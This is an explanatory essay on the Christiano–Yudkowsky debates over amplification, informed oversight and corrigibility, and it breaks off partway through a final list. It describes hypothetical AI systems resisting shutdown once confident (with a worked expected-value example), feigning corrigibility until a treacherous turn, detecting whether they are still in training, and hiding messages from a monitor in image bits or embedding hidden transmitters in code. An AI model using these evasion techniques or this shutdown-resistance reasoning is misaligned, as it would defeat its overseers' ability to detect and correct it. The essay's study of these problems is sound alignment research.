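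Dai replied in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that the group would lose more than French. When he tried to help someone while leaving that person in control, he noticed that he built a mental picture of the person, used it to interpret requests, and weighed each request against the person's values and need to stay in charge. Much of this depends on knowledge that Dai could not put into words. An overseer who learned it in small pieces would take requests too literally and have no independent judgement of what the user wanted.

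The group could try to learn these skills from outsiders, but Dai thought this would recreate the dilemma. Questioning an outsider in large pieces may corrupt that person and teach the group a corrupted idea of helpfulness, while using small pieces would miss the same knowledge as before. Dai concluded that corrigibility could not be learned safely, at least not in a way that was clear to him.

In one of Dai's examples, a user asks for money and the AI secretly hacks his bank because it does not know that he would disapprove. Christiano called this a failure of competence, not of corrigibility. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the theft because it expected the user to object, or if it weakened his usual ways of objecting. Christiano thought designers could more plausibly prevent these failures, because they require the system to do something actively wrong. Dai had linked mistakes with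 manipulation, but under this distinction a very literal overseer may make many mistakes without trying to manipulate anyone. However, Christiano still needs the overseer to recognise manipulation when an assistant suggests it, and that seems to require some of the tacit understanding of people that Dai expected it to lose.

Christiano called Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection", and Dai acknowledged that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. In the same thread, Saunders wrote that an overseer with plenty of information might be competent but fail to keep its assistants from working against the user, while one with very little might be safe in that respect but not competent enough to be useful. He did not know whether any amount in between would make the overseer both safe and competent enough.

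Saunders hoped that AI researchers with plenty of time could train an overseer to notice an ambiguous request that he might otherwise miss in fifteen minutes. Dai answered that the overseer would then be following an algorithm someone else had worked out, and asked why the researchers should not program it into a computer directly. Christiano thought the main reason was speed, since the algorithm might work but be far too slow to run, and the loop could train a fast approximation of it. He also thought that people who see only small inputs can still express much more than hand-written code can.

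This reply makes amplification more plausible but weakens much of its original appeal, which came from the idea that the group would think as its human members do. A person who applies a prepared procedure to two words at a time contributes little of what made a human worth consulting. In his essay on security, Christiano guessed that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50% chance it would use an explicit set of basic reasoning steps that researchers understood, and a 50% chance it would use a messy set learned from humans. He thought finding the explicit set was the most likely way for MIRI's style of research to add value.

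### What came of the proposed experiments

Christiano had already informally tested whether people can recover a skill they cannot explain. Inspired by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, he played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. One debater might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defend this by claiming that two lines meet at a 60-degree angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which is all the judge may look at. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and took this as strong evidence that amplification could recognise images. Three rounds are weak evidence, but they are relevant to the kind of example Dai raised, since people cannot explain how they recognise a cat either.

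Ought, a nonprofit, was the main organisation to take up the subject. It studied what it called factored cognition, which *AGISF Week 4*, an introduction to the field, defines as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's early experiments were about high-bandwidth overseers. A typical question was whether someone could solve a textbook mathematics problem in fifteen minutes by delegating parts of it to people who don't know the material and also have fifteen minutes each. Success would count against Yudkowsky's claim that such groups cannot do hard intellectual work, but it would not show that they could withstand a hostile message designed to fool them.

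In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano was optimistic that, "within something like 1-2 years", good demonstrations would show people breaking down problems like the invention of Hessian-free optimisation without acting as human transistors. He did not expect anyone to carry out such a task from beginning to end. Ordinary people would stand in for some parts of the reasoning, and the group would work out in detail any of those parts that a sceptic challenged.

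Two years later another reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, and the answer in the thread was "I think not." Christiano reported reasonable progress on some physics problems, which he considered easier than Hessian-free optimisation but difficult in similar ways. He admitted that progress was "much slower than I had hoped" and invited readers to check again in a year and count a lack of improvement as further evidence. The delay supports Yudkowsky only weakly, since many research projects take longer than planned. But Christiano had proposed settling the disagreement with experiments, and they had not settled it by the date he gave.

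Ought meanwhile switched from testing factored cognition to testing factored evaluation. Rohin Shah explained that in factored cognition the new assistant learns to imitate the group's answers, while in factored evaluation the group only evaluates answers, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to get good evaluations. Evaluating an answer is often easier than producing one, but the change also brings the design closer to what Yudkowsky had warned about, a trained process that tries to win approval from a group of limited judges.

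Later work has kept the general idea that people need AI help to judge AI systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) plans to use AI as well as humans to oversee sufficiently powerful systems. Much of the research on how to do this concerns debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge. The British government's AI Security Institute lists the original 2018 proposal and three successors: a version with cross-examination (2020), "doubly-efficient debate" (2023) and "prover-estimator debate" (2025). It considers each of them insufficient in some way and invites researchers to improve them.

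## Detecting effects the overseer did not ask for

Debate and factored evaluation help a judge decide whether an answer is good, but a good answer can still do something that nobody asked for. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky treated this as a separate problem and called it "X-and-only-X". People can easily check and train for a property X, but they also want to know that the process behind the answer aimed only at X and did not add something harmful, Y, that is hard to detect in the answer.

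### The Rubik's Cube program

Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that writes a program for solving Rubik's Cubes. Testers can run the program on many scrambled cubes and count the steps it takes, and a training procedure can use the results to score the system. If the program also drives the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals, it still passes every test, because the tests measure only how well it solves cubes.

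An output can influence the person who checks it even when every figure in it is correct. Suppose Hugh asks Arthur to compare three suppliers. Hugh checks every figure in the report, finds them all correct, and is satisfied. But Arthur has ordered and worded the report so that Hugh will choose the supplier whose contract gives Arthur more computing power. Hugh's check would miss this influence whether Arthur planned the wording or a search selected it.

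One commenter on the essay suggested that an approval-directed agent would try hard to leave the transmitter out, since people obviously wouldn't approve of it. He added that most of the difficulty would then lie in training an agent that really has this attitude rather than an approximation of it.

Yudkowsky thought the problem was solvable, but that this and similar difficulties could well add two years to the development of a safe system. A team that cares only about X can turn its test for X into a score and train as hard as it likes, while a careful team also has to invent ways to rule out Y.

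Christiano described the cause slightly differently. He said that using reinforcement learning to optimise an agent only for X is liable to produce one that itself pursues Y, and whose actions then serve both X and Y. Another commenter quoted an analogy Yudkowsky used in an interview with Sam Harris. Natural selection optimised humans only for spreading their genes, yet humans have hundreds of other goals and no explicit goal of spreading their genes.

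Christiano replied that evolution made no effort to prevent this. AI designers could train an agent on cases where X and other possible goals call for different behavior, including cases where nobody appears to be watching, and could try to find out what the agent expects to happen. The commenter agreed that this weakened the analogy. Christiano also thought X-and-only-X was as much a problem for other approaches to alignment as for his own, and he didn't expect MIRI's theoretical work to make the problem much easier.

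### Why Yudkowsky wanted an exact imitation

Yudkowsky was most interested in Christiano's work on exactly imitating a human, which he thought would avoid the problem entirely. An exact imitation would have the same properties as the human and no others, so if the human would not hide a transmitter in a program, neither would the imitation. Training a system to earn the human's approval does not guarantee this. Yudkowsky was willing to call Christiano "reasonably aligned" and was more or less content for someone like him to be given great power if he was expected to hand it back.

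He objected that imitating a person exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. A Go program that a scholar could not tell from Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, would be harder to build than one that beats him. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pen and paper, because doing so takes all of the calculator's abilities on top of the human's own. A machine that could pass as human under any questioning would therefore probably have to be smarter than any person. Another commenter argued more simply that there are many ways to be as good as someone at a task but very few ways to be indistinguishable from them.

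MIRI's researchers had raised a milder form of this doubt two years earlier. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) considered a system that imitates an engineer designing a new type of jet engine. The system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which might be much harder to learn than engine design.

Yudkowsky argued that people would be able to build dangerous AI before they could build an exact imitator, in which case imitation would come too late to help. He also argued that the imitator would itself be an unaligned superintelligence, so its designers would have to isolate it completely. They could not even let it choose questions to ask humans, since it might use the questions to influence them, so it would have to learn from examples that other people had picked. Otherwise, the designers would need a way to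 make it imitate faithfully, which would require solving much of the alignment problem.

### How inexact an imitation can be

A less capable machine would produce an imperfect imitation. Yudkowsky thought that its safety would depend on how it differed from the original.

| Imitation | Protection against hidden effects, in Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|
| Exact | Complete |
| Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points, known to differ in no other way | Pretty good |
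| Output within a small numerical distance of the human's | Lost quickly against a clever adversary |
| A human judge cannot tell it from a human | None against effects that a human cannot detect |

A slightly duller Christiano would make more mistakes, but he still wouldn't put a transmitter in the program. Numerical closeness is much less reassuring, because a tiny, carefully chosen change can have a large effect. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the written version of a talk by Taylor, gives an example from image recognition. Researchers took a photograph that a classifier had labelled a panda with 57% confidence and changed it so slightly that it looked the same. The classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

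The last row of the table matters most in practice, because designers can train for it. In one common method, an imitator produces pictures or answers and learns to fool a second system, the distinguisher, which guesses whether each one came from a human. Taylor asked whether the distinguisher has to be smarter than the imitator and, if so, by how much. A weaker distinguisher would let the imitator do very inhuman things as long as they were subtle. Taylor and colleagues gave the example of a distinguisher that understands grammar but not content, which would teach the imitator to write grammatical answers whether or not they were correct.

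Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve X-and-only-X, but he did not think it was plausible and was not relying on it. He was willing to use imitations that "mess up all over the place" as long as they contained no harmful optimisation. The designers would then need to show only that nothing inside the imitation is optimising for Y, rather than that the imitation is close to a human. This is a more realistic aim, but the human's good character no longer guarantees that it is met.

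### Christiano's two requirements

Christiano proposed to deal with X-and-only-X in two steps. First, the overseer should be able to tell when an agent has optimised a proposed action for some undesirable effect. He thought a smarter overseer could do this if it had enough insight into the agent's reasoning, and he called the problem of providing this insight "informed oversight". Second, the designers need reliability, which means finding the rare situations in which the agent would behave badly, or showing that there aren't any.

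The overseer has to find a program that contains a transmitter and also recognise the transmitter. Suppose the agent adds a transmitter to only one program in ten million. An overseer who recognises transmitters perfectly and inspects a million programs has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. A search for bad behaviour might find such a program, but the overseer couldn't tell that the search had succeeded without recognising the transmitter.

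Christiano called both steps hard problems even if amplification can supply the smarter overseer, but he saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. If Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he wrote, "then I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed."

### Plagiarised novels and cat pictures

Christiano had been writing about informed oversight since at least 2016. MIRI took up the problem that year, listing it in the July announcement of its machine-learning agenda as one of three topics about act-based agents. In the agenda, MIRI credits Christiano with the problem and says that conversations with him inspired some of the other topics. Both were working on informed oversight two years before Yudkowsky's essay.

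Taylor and colleagues began by assuming that a smarter agent, given time, can adequately oversee a simpler one. They imagined a system that learns to write novels from a collection of human novels. By many measures it is less intelligent than the human who grades it, but it can copy an existing book and reword it enough to defeat a text search. The human would recognise the copy at once if he had both books side by side, but he would first have to find the original among all the novels it might have come from. As Christiano had pointed out, an overseer who is merely cleverer than the system can still miss bad actions that are easier to carry out than to detect.

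In their second example, system A makes pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't sending messages to a third system, C. A can encrypt a message with C's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only C can decrypt. A then hides the encrypted message in the lowest-order bits of the picture, which affect each colour too slightly for anyone to see. The encrypted message looks like random noise, and so do those bits in an honest picture, so B cannot tell whether a picture contains a message, however intelligent B is.

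B could overwrite those bits with random ones, but only because it knows where A might hide a message. Taylor and colleagues wanted a general strategy, since a system can depart from its task in many ways that are hard to detect. The example also suggests why Christiano asked for insight into the agent's reasoning as well as a smarter overseer. B learns nothing from the picture, but it would see A encrypting a message if it could follow how A chose the bits.

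Taylor and colleagues distinguished informed oversight from scalable oversight, a problem described that year in a paper Christiano co-authored. Scalable oversight deals with cases where human feedback is expensive, while informed oversight deals with systems that are complex and may be deceptive, even if feedback is cheap.

### A report alongside the action

In 2016, Christiano suggested training the agent to produce an action together with a report that helps the overseer evaluate it. For the novel, the report could list the works the story refers to or copies from.

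The agent needs a reason to write an honest report. Suppose a plagiarised novel earns a rating of 0.9 if nobody notices and 0.1 if the report names the original. An agent that gets only this rating will not name the original. Taylor and colleagues therefore wanted the overseer to rate the report separately for how informative it is, even when the information lowers the novel's rating. But an overseer who doesn't know about the original cannot mark the report down for omitting it. Someone at Taylor's talk evidently saw this problem, because MIRI's written version includes a question about whether the report would have the same problems as the story.

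It was also not known what form the report should take. A list of sources exposes plagiarism but not a hidden message. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that if the system can also commit a third offence its designers have not thought of, it is unclear what kind of report would be open-ended enough to reveal it.

Taylor tried another approach in *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*. If the overseer rates many strategies as good, the agent may pick among them arbitrarily, even though some may only look good. Her proposal adds a reward for entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices. Suppose 1,000 strategies look equally good and one of them is harmful. An agent that chooses arbitrarily might settle on the harmful one every time, whereas an agent that spreads its choices evenly would use it 0.1% of the time. This helps if harmful strategies are rare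 among those that look good, but it does little if most are harmful.

By 2018, Christiano was considering a closer connection between the agent and its report, in which one network would choose the action, another would write the explanation, and the two would share weights, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. The explaining network could then draw on whatever the acting network had learned. The designers would still have to train it to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) later focused on this problem.

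In his 2019 exchange with Dai, Christiano explained why an overseer that is smarter overall than the agent might still know less. Training repeatedly adjusts the agent until its actions work, and the agent picks up ways of reasoning about the world as it does so. The overseer can study the same data, but Christiano saw no obvious guarantee that its methods would capture everything the agent had learned. He wanted the overseer to know everything the agent knows, which is much more demanding than being smarter overall.

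Dai also asked whether informed oversight was just part of preventing rare disasters, since plagiarism hardly seemed catastrophic. Christiano said informed oversight was also necessary for getting good behaviour from ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that gets high ratings for plagiarised novels learns to plagiarise, even if no part of it intends harm.

### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training improves an agent's average performance, which can be excellent even if the agent behaves badly in a few situations. An optimization daemon inside the agent might wait for one of those situations before it misbehaves. Christiano therefore wanted techniques that improve worst-case performance, and he referred to three in his replies to Yudkowsky.

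In adversarial training, designers search for situations in which the agent is especially likely to behave badly, often using another AI system, and then train the agent on them. For the Rubik's Cube program, the search might reveal that the agent adds the transmitter only when the cube starts in an unusual position. In verification, designers try to prove mathematically that the agent will never behave badly in a given range of situations. Transparency means understanding the agent's internal workings well enough to see why it won't behave badly.

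Adversarial training is the easiest method to picture, but it covers only the situations that the search finds. A proof would cover every situation in its range, but someone would first have to define "sends a hidden signal" or "manipulates the overseer" precisely enough for a proof. Transparency could expose a harmful process before it acts, if the overseer can recognise it.

One commenter asked whether the two-step answer works only if the agent is already aiming at something fairly safe, such as imitating a human or earning approval, which would leave only a few harmful effects it might also be pursuing. Christiano didn't think so, though he wasn't sure he had understood the question. If he was right, the two-step answer doesn't depend on the imitation being nearly human, but the overseer has to be ready for a much wider range of hidden effects.

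### Catching a dishonest predictor

Christiano had earlier listed another possible route to reliability, and Yudkowsky tried to work out what it would require. As Yudkowsky understood it, designers would train about a million smart systems to predict what a human will do, varied enough that at least one aims only to predict faithfully. Whenever the predictions differ enough, the designers ask a real human and discard the systems that were wrong. A dishonest system might behave well for a long time before making a bad prediction, but the designers could pause and run a test whenever it did.

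Yudkowsky estimated how many tests this would take, and MIRI's copy of his essay preserves the figures. Suppose a large group of imitated humans exchanges 10¹⁵ messages, and an attacker needs to corrupt 10⁹ of them, or one in a million. A dishonest predictor can then get by with a one-in-a-million chance of replacing any given message with a harmful one. It has to take this probability away from the messages a real human might send, so it gives each of those only 0.999999 times the probability that an honest predictor does. Every test against a real human lowers its odds by that factor. After n tests, the odds have fallen by

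(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

A million tests lower the odds only by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Reaching 1,000:1 against the dishonest predictor takes 1,000,000 × ln 1,000, or about seven million tests. Each test requires a person to think for a day, so at 250 working days a year, that is about 28,000 years of work.

A large number of dishonest predictors would make matters worse. Some could gamble on particular outcomes, as if betting on coin flips. Yudkowsky calculated that out of a million, a thousand could gain a 1,000:1 lead by luck. The designers would have to overcome this lead and then build their own 1,000:1 case, which would take about 14 million tests. He tentatively thought they might need 14 million tests for each predictor they wanted to remove. He also worried about where anyone would find millions of people smart and trustworthy enough to be tested.

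In Yudkowsky's method, the designers also compare the probabilities each predictor assigns to every possible message. With 100-word messages and a 10,000-word vocabulary, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages, far too many for any real computer to list. He acknowledged that he might be missing a mathematical trick. Part of this difficulty seems avoidable, because a predictor that writes one word at a time can give the probability of any message by multiplying the probabilities of its words. That is enough to score the predictor against what a human wrote, though finding where two predictors disagree is a separate task.

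Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, the number of tests needed per dishonest predictor could stay constant as the dishonesty becomes rarer, though his reply did not include a derivation. He called this a tricky mathematical problem but not a very frightening one compared with the others. Fewer tests would certainly be needed if designers could force a predictor's dishonesty into a few recognisable situations. For example, if a dishonest predictor gives the true answer half the probability that an honest one does in those situations, each test there halves its odds relative to the honest predictor, and ten tests take it from even odds to 1,024:1 against.

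### Why Christiano gave up on ensembles

The scheme's second problem was that it ran a million predictors to do the work of one. Christiano agreed that anyone whose system ran a million times slower was "out of luck", and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would make competing almost hopeless. He had hoped to represent all the predictors implicitly inside a single system instead of running each one separately. In 2019 he told Dai that the overseer could use ten times as much computation as the agent if it evaluated fewer than a tenth of the agent's decisions.

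By the time he replied to Yudkowsky, Christiano had become quite pessimistic about implicit ensembles, partly because even a million predictors might not include an honest one. He said the ensemble was one of three techniques he had listed when Yudkowsky asked how he could possibly solve the problem, and that it had never been necessary. He had meanwhile become more optimistic about verification and transparency. Yudkowsky's estimate therefore counts against a method Christiano no longer favoured, but it does not show that reliability is impossible.

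Yudkowsky also said he would take a practical interest in amplification if the imperfect imitations kept the goodness of the people they imitated through repeated rounds of training, and were together capable enough to make a decisive difference to the world. The designers would also need some way to trust the imitations, using perhaps 100 carefully chosen people and slowing the system by a factor of about 20, not a million. Christiano replied that needing a million people would not necessarily rule the plan out, and that he and Yudkowsky disagreed almost entirely about technical matters.

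Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay in his *Alignment Newsletter*, worried less about the ensembles than about exact imitation and whether groups can break hard tasks into parts. He was somewhat optimistic that informed oversight could work with strong tools for understanding a network's internals, but much less so if those tools proved insufficient and designers had to fall back on methods such as verification, which he thought unlikely to scale that far.

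## Whether a machine can be trained to stay corrigible

An overseer can find any hidden effects of a machine much more easily if the machine helps look for them. Christiano hoped to train systems that would be disposed to help, and much of his optimism about amplification depended on this. He argued for the idea on 10 June 2017 in an essay titled *Corrigibility*, the same title as MIRI's earlier paper by Soares and colleagues. Yudkowsky objected in 2018 in a long reply to Alex Zhu's questions and answers about Christiano's agenda.

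### The basin argument

Christiano wanted AI systems that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed about what the systems were doing, clarify his own preferences and keep effective control of his resources. He also wanted them to make sure that later systems did the same. He called such an agent corrigible, using the word "in the broadest possible sense". MIRI's 2015 conditions mainly require an agent not to obstruct or deceive its programmers, while Christiano's also require it to make its overseer better informed and better at deciding.

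His argument has five steps:

1. An overseer's short-term preferences include preferences about the agent itself. He wants it to turn off when he presses the button, and he doesn't want it to mislead him.
2. An act-based agent serves those preferences. If the overseer is usually unhappy with how corrigible it is, the agent must be mistaken about what he wants.
3. Even a crude model of people is enough to avoid most such mistakes.
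4. A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows them only roughly, it can tell that he would want its knowledge of them to improve.
5. Small errors therefore tend to shrink, and agents that start out with many different errors end up in the same acceptable place.

Christiano described corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an AI that started out sufficiently corrigible would tend to become more so. He compared AI development to walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas he thought many people pictured a balance beam, where any slip is fatal.

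The first two steps let Christiano avoid the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues had studied. His agent needs no carefully balanced incentives, because it turns off when the overseer wants it to. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification, and treated an agent with preferences about its own utility function as an odd exception. Christiano suspected that this exception would be the normal case for powerful AI, as it is for humans.

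Yudkowsky had objected to the third step because he thought "easy to predict" was a very human-centred judgement. Christiano answered that judging whether a described plan misleads someone is easier than inventing a strategically deceptive plan. An agent that is considering an action because it is manipulative should therefore be able to predict that the overseer will object. This is a good argument about planned manipulation, but it is weaker for manipulation that arises through selection, which can occur without any part of the system recognising it as manipulative.

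A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the fourth step. Suppose each new generation of a system adds one unit of error to its understanding of what the overseer wants. If nobody corrects the errors, there are 50 units after 50 generations. If each generation first helps the overseer remove half of the error it inherited, the total settles at two units, whether it started at zero or at five. But this correction continues only while the system is corrigible enough to help. If an agent with more than ten units of error starts to hide its faults, a single jump from two to twelve ends the correction.

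Christiano accepted this limit. He wrote that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly make it lose its corrigibility, and that designers had to build agents whose likely errors would correct themselves. He also granted that an agent has to learn corrigible reasoning, so corrigibility cannot protect against failures of the learning itself. For those failures he relied on other methods, chiefly adversarial training.

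Christiano didn't think every obedient agent would be in the basin. An agent might cooperate only because it shares the overseer's long-term values and sees that cooperation serves those values. If its values differ slightly from the overseer's, the two become adversaries and the cooperation ends. He saw the same danger in machines that infer a person's values from behaviour, since their conclusions will probably differ a little from those the person would reach on reflection.

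In a postscript, Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky's view that corrigibility has a "simple core" matched his own intuition that corrigible behaviour is easy to learn. But Yudkowsky wanted a principle simple enough for people to write down and check. He feared that a system that seemed corrigible while it was less intelligent than humans might do something extreme when it became more intelligent and reconsidered the principle. Christiano replied that the principle would influence how the agent reasons rather than be something it explicitly considers. He gave about a 50% chance of finding a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance.

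### Squiggles

Yudkowsky's first objection in 2018 was to step three and the training behind it. He thought Christiano often reasoned as if training for X produced X. In his view, it produces something that mostly fits X but has "weird squiggles", ordinary-looking inputs that make the system behave in ways nobody intended. For example, a classifier labels an altered photograph of a panda a gibbon. He did not believe any feasible amount of computing power would remove all the squiggles, although he would have recommended giving Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on the problem, a billion dollars if Goodfellow said he could use it productively.

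Mishandling a few unusual inputs may not matter for a program that sorts photos. Yudkowsky worried that a powerful system would generate its own unusual inputs, because any plan that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random plan. The system would therefore keep encountering situations where its training is least reliable. A squiggle (an unintended quirk in what the system learned) could also grow into an optimization daemon (an unintended optimizer within the system).

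Yudkowsky argued that the loop of amplification and distillation makes this worse because each agent helps to train the next. Gradient descent has no aims of its own, but it can still produce an agent full of squiggles, and that agent would not be a neutral trainer for its successor. He also thought the first agent would already have to be dangerously intelligent. He wrote that a human with an IQ of 100 would not build an aligned mind with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years.

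Yudkowsky didn't expect such a complicated scheme to work on the first try, with only six months of extra work to stabilise it. He compared it to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pit an imitator against a distinguisher. If Christiano were right, he said, GANs would have worked almost immediately and researchers would have made them very stable within six months.

Christiano pointed out that, by Goodfellow's account, GANs had worked on the night he thought of them. This addresses only half of the comparison, since researchers were still struggling to make GANs stable years later. Christiano said a similar experience with alignment would be fine. The methods didn't have to work on the first try, because researchers could test them on many small systems whose failures would not be catastrophic. But the extra work had to stay small compared with the work of scaling up the AI, and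 people had to be able to do both at the same time.

Christiano compared the aim to writing a cryptography library. Getting the library to work and making the first few improvements to its strength take effort, but after that its users can keep up with faster computers by choosing longer keys. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment would scale like this, and believed Yudkowsky put the chance at under 10%. Christiano said this was not the crux of their larger disagreement, because even if Yudkowsky convinced him completely, he would still be far from accepting MIRI's public position.

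### Retraining and a wide margin

On the squiggles, Christiano agreed that a system trained on normal inputs may fail when powerful optimisation later produces strange ones. He proposed to train the system on exactly the strange inputs it was producing and to keep retraining it as they changed, so that if it failed on a small fraction of new inputs, it would learn from those failures.

That works only if the system and its overseers survive each failure. Christiano thought the hard case was a system that meets something unfamiliar and fails by dismantling the mechanism that was supposed to correct it. His second answer was that the system only had to avoid catastrophic failures, not fit the intended behaviour exactly. A failure was catastrophic if people could never recover from it, even if it happened in the laboratory. Designers could draw "an extremely wide safety margin" around the dangerous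 behaviour and let the system be very cautious near it.

In the earlier example of an AI that protects a computer network, an exact fit would mean always judging correctly whether a change to the logging software is legitimate. With a wide margin, the system could leave the logging software alone and ask a person to make the change. It would sometimes refuse to do something harmless, which delays work but does no lasting damage. A squiggle that turns one harmless action into another doesn't matter in this scheme, but a squiggle would still be a problem if it made the system disable the logs.

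Christiano hoped that keeping the margin would not make the task much harder for the model to learn, and that designers could train for it by distinguishing models that always keep the margin from models that would fail catastrophically in some case. He told Yudkowsky, "I don't feel like you are engaging with this basic hope." He didn't know whether Yudkowsky had failed to understand it or was trying to convey some very subtle intuition that Christiano had missed. Yudkowsky had been similarly unsure about Christiano's view. He wrote out answers for an "imaginary Paul" and predicted that the real Paul would say his idea was something else.

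One commenter doubted that anyone could separate avoiding catastrophe from the rest of a large task. If people use an AI to help prevent a nuclear war, small decisions that all err in the same direction could together be catastrophic, even if none would be alone. Voting among several copies of the AI would not help, because the copies would share the mistake. This is a serious problem for the margin, because designers can more easily keep a system away from the logging software than from a bad overall strategy.

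Another criticism in the thread was that the value of a system's behaviour is often not the sum of the values of its separate decisions. A single wrong character can make a whole program crash. Christiano replied that the overseer would have to account for such connections when rating each decision, because the margin was not meant to handle them. The margin therefore depends on informed oversight, and he thought his systems could compete with unaligned ones only if the overseer had enough insight into what they had learned.

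A long exchange in the same thread concerned how to verify the margin. The group that oversees a newly trained agent has to find any input on which the agent would work against its users. A commenter objected that a group that does this well on average might still fail for the one agent that matters. Christiano answered that the group could be given the same task repeatedly for the current agent. A 90% success rate would mean that 10% of the tests miss the problem, not that the agent misbehaves on 10% of its inputs. Repeated tests can therefore turn good average performance into a guarantee about the worst case.

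The commenter then asked what would happen if the failures came one after another. The mathematics Christiano had in mind limits the total number of errors a learner makes over a long run, but not when they occur. A learner that could make 1,000 more errors within the limit could fail the next 1,000 tests in a row. Christiano agreed, and said the designers would then need to run 1,001 tests, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training. He also agreed that errors left over from training could appear once the system is in use, when human feedback may be too slow. He was relatively optimistic that designers could avoid this by asking the human only very small questions or by removing the human.

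### Seeming corrigible

A commenter on the same thread suspected there was a broad basin of "seeming corrigible until you can perform a treacherous turn", but no broad basin of true corrigibility. The commenter imagined an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on doing exactly what a corrigible agent would do. It spends the other 1% checking whether it is still in training and, if it isn't, deciding whether to turn on its overseers. The commenter argued that overseers would need to understand the agent's thinking completely to find that 1%.

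Christiano replied that such an agent is not in the basin. In his view, only a distinct event can take an agent out of a broad basin, so tiny losses of corrigibility don't add up to a disaster. Designers still have to prevent that event, and for this he relied on the three methods he had named for improving worst-case performance.

He did suggest some new ways to make adversarial training harder to evade. The testing system could set the agent's internal activations directly, to create situations that no real input produces. It could share the agent's internal workings, so that whatever the agent uses to decide when to turn against people also helps the tester find those situations. Or it could have an easier job than the agent, such as finding any input on which the agent has a remotely suspicious thought. He added that training gives an agent no reason to keep a skill it never uses. A hidden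 plan would therefore have to rely on parts of the network that also do useful work, which he thought might make it easier to find.

The 99% agent remains possible, and Christiano did not claim otherwise. His reply largely limits the basin argument to gradual drift. Almost all of the protection against a hidden, sudden change has to come from techniques that he regarded as unsolved research problems.

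### Deference and the number 51

Yudkowsky's second objection was that a machine would tend to stop deferring as it became more intelligent. He agreed that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than human values as a whole. But he thought that core would be very hard to find by training on human-labelled examples, because deference is "an unusually anti-natural shape for cognition".

Yudkowsky explained this with a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime, although it is 3 times 17. The mind would have to act on this belief even when doing so put it at a disadvantage, and never suspect that it was false. It also could not learn to work around the belief, for example by treating 51 as prime in conversation and as composite in its engineering. In every other respect it would be perfectly competent, and able to improve and rewrite itself. Yudkowsky thought that a fairly simple design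 for such a mind exists. But he thought nobody would find it by training a system on examples of what people would expect if 51 were prime, because nearly everything else the mind learned would be evidence against the belief.

In his view, deference is under the same kind of pressure. He wrote that "non-deference converges really hard", meaning that almost any detailed way of thinking leads to it. An agent that can predict the results of its actions will sometimes see that the overseer is about to make things worse by the agent's own standards, and each time the reasoning that makes it competent will imply that it should ignore the overseer.

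The comparison is inexact because arithmetic contradicts the belief about 51, whereas no fact contradicts a desire to follow someone's instructions. Yudkowsky acknowledged that intelligent minds can have many different utility functions without any pressure to change them. His argument also needed the premise that deference does not reduce to a simple utility function. He said that behavior that doesn't reduce to one is hard to preserve as a system becomes more capable. For support, he cited an Arbital article on what he called fully updated deference.

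That argument is about machines that defer because they are uncertain. Designers might tell an agent that its goal is whatever the programmers really want, and that the programmers know more about this than it does. The agent would then let the programmers switch it off, since their decision to do so is evidence that it is making a mistake. But it would do better, by its own standards, to learn everything it can about the programmers and then act on that knowledge. Once it has fully updated its beliefs, their objections give it no new information, and it has no further reason to defer.

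Suppose the agent has a plan worth 1 if the plan is good and −3 if it is bad, while a shutdown is worth 0. The programmers always stop bad plans, but they also stop 2% of good ones by mistake. If p is the agent's probability that its plan is good, then

letting them decide: 0.98p

resisting shutdown: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

At p = 0.7, letting the programmers decide is worth 0.69 and resisting is worth −0.2, so the agent defers. Above about p = 0.993, resisting is worth more. If the designers wrongly defined what the agent should learn about, it may become 99.9% certain of the wrong thing and will then resist the people who could correct it.

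Christiano's proposal largely avoids this version of the problem. His agent's willingness to turn off isn't supposed to depend on the button giving it new evidence about its goal, and he had warned in 2017 about agents that infer a person's values slightly wrongly. The argument would apply to his agent if training gave it long-term goals of its own and it cooperated as a means to achieve them.

Yudkowsky's other example was of humans who had to defer to aliens that eat babies. He did not think that great respect for the aliens, or hard training in childhood, would make them defer indefinitely. He thought a person of average intelligence might keep deferring, but someone with an IQ of 1,000 who understood the aliens exactly, had worked out decision theory and was rewriting his own mind would probably stop. He reluctantly compared this to a child raised to believe the Bible, whose way of forming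 beliefs would at some point "explode" if somebody kept making him smarter.

A later commenter answered that religious faith may collapse because it rests on factual claims, but that a wish to help others on their own terms doesn't have to rest on any. The commenter also thought the alien example combined two claims. Adults with settled values would surely refuse to defer to baby-eaters, but it doesn't follow that someone raised from birth to serve them would refuse too.

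Christiano thought Yudkowsky was answering a question he had not asked. He distinguished three:

- Can people combine several agents into a stronger one without adding optimisation that resists correction?
- How much larger does a model have to be if it must behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its task well?
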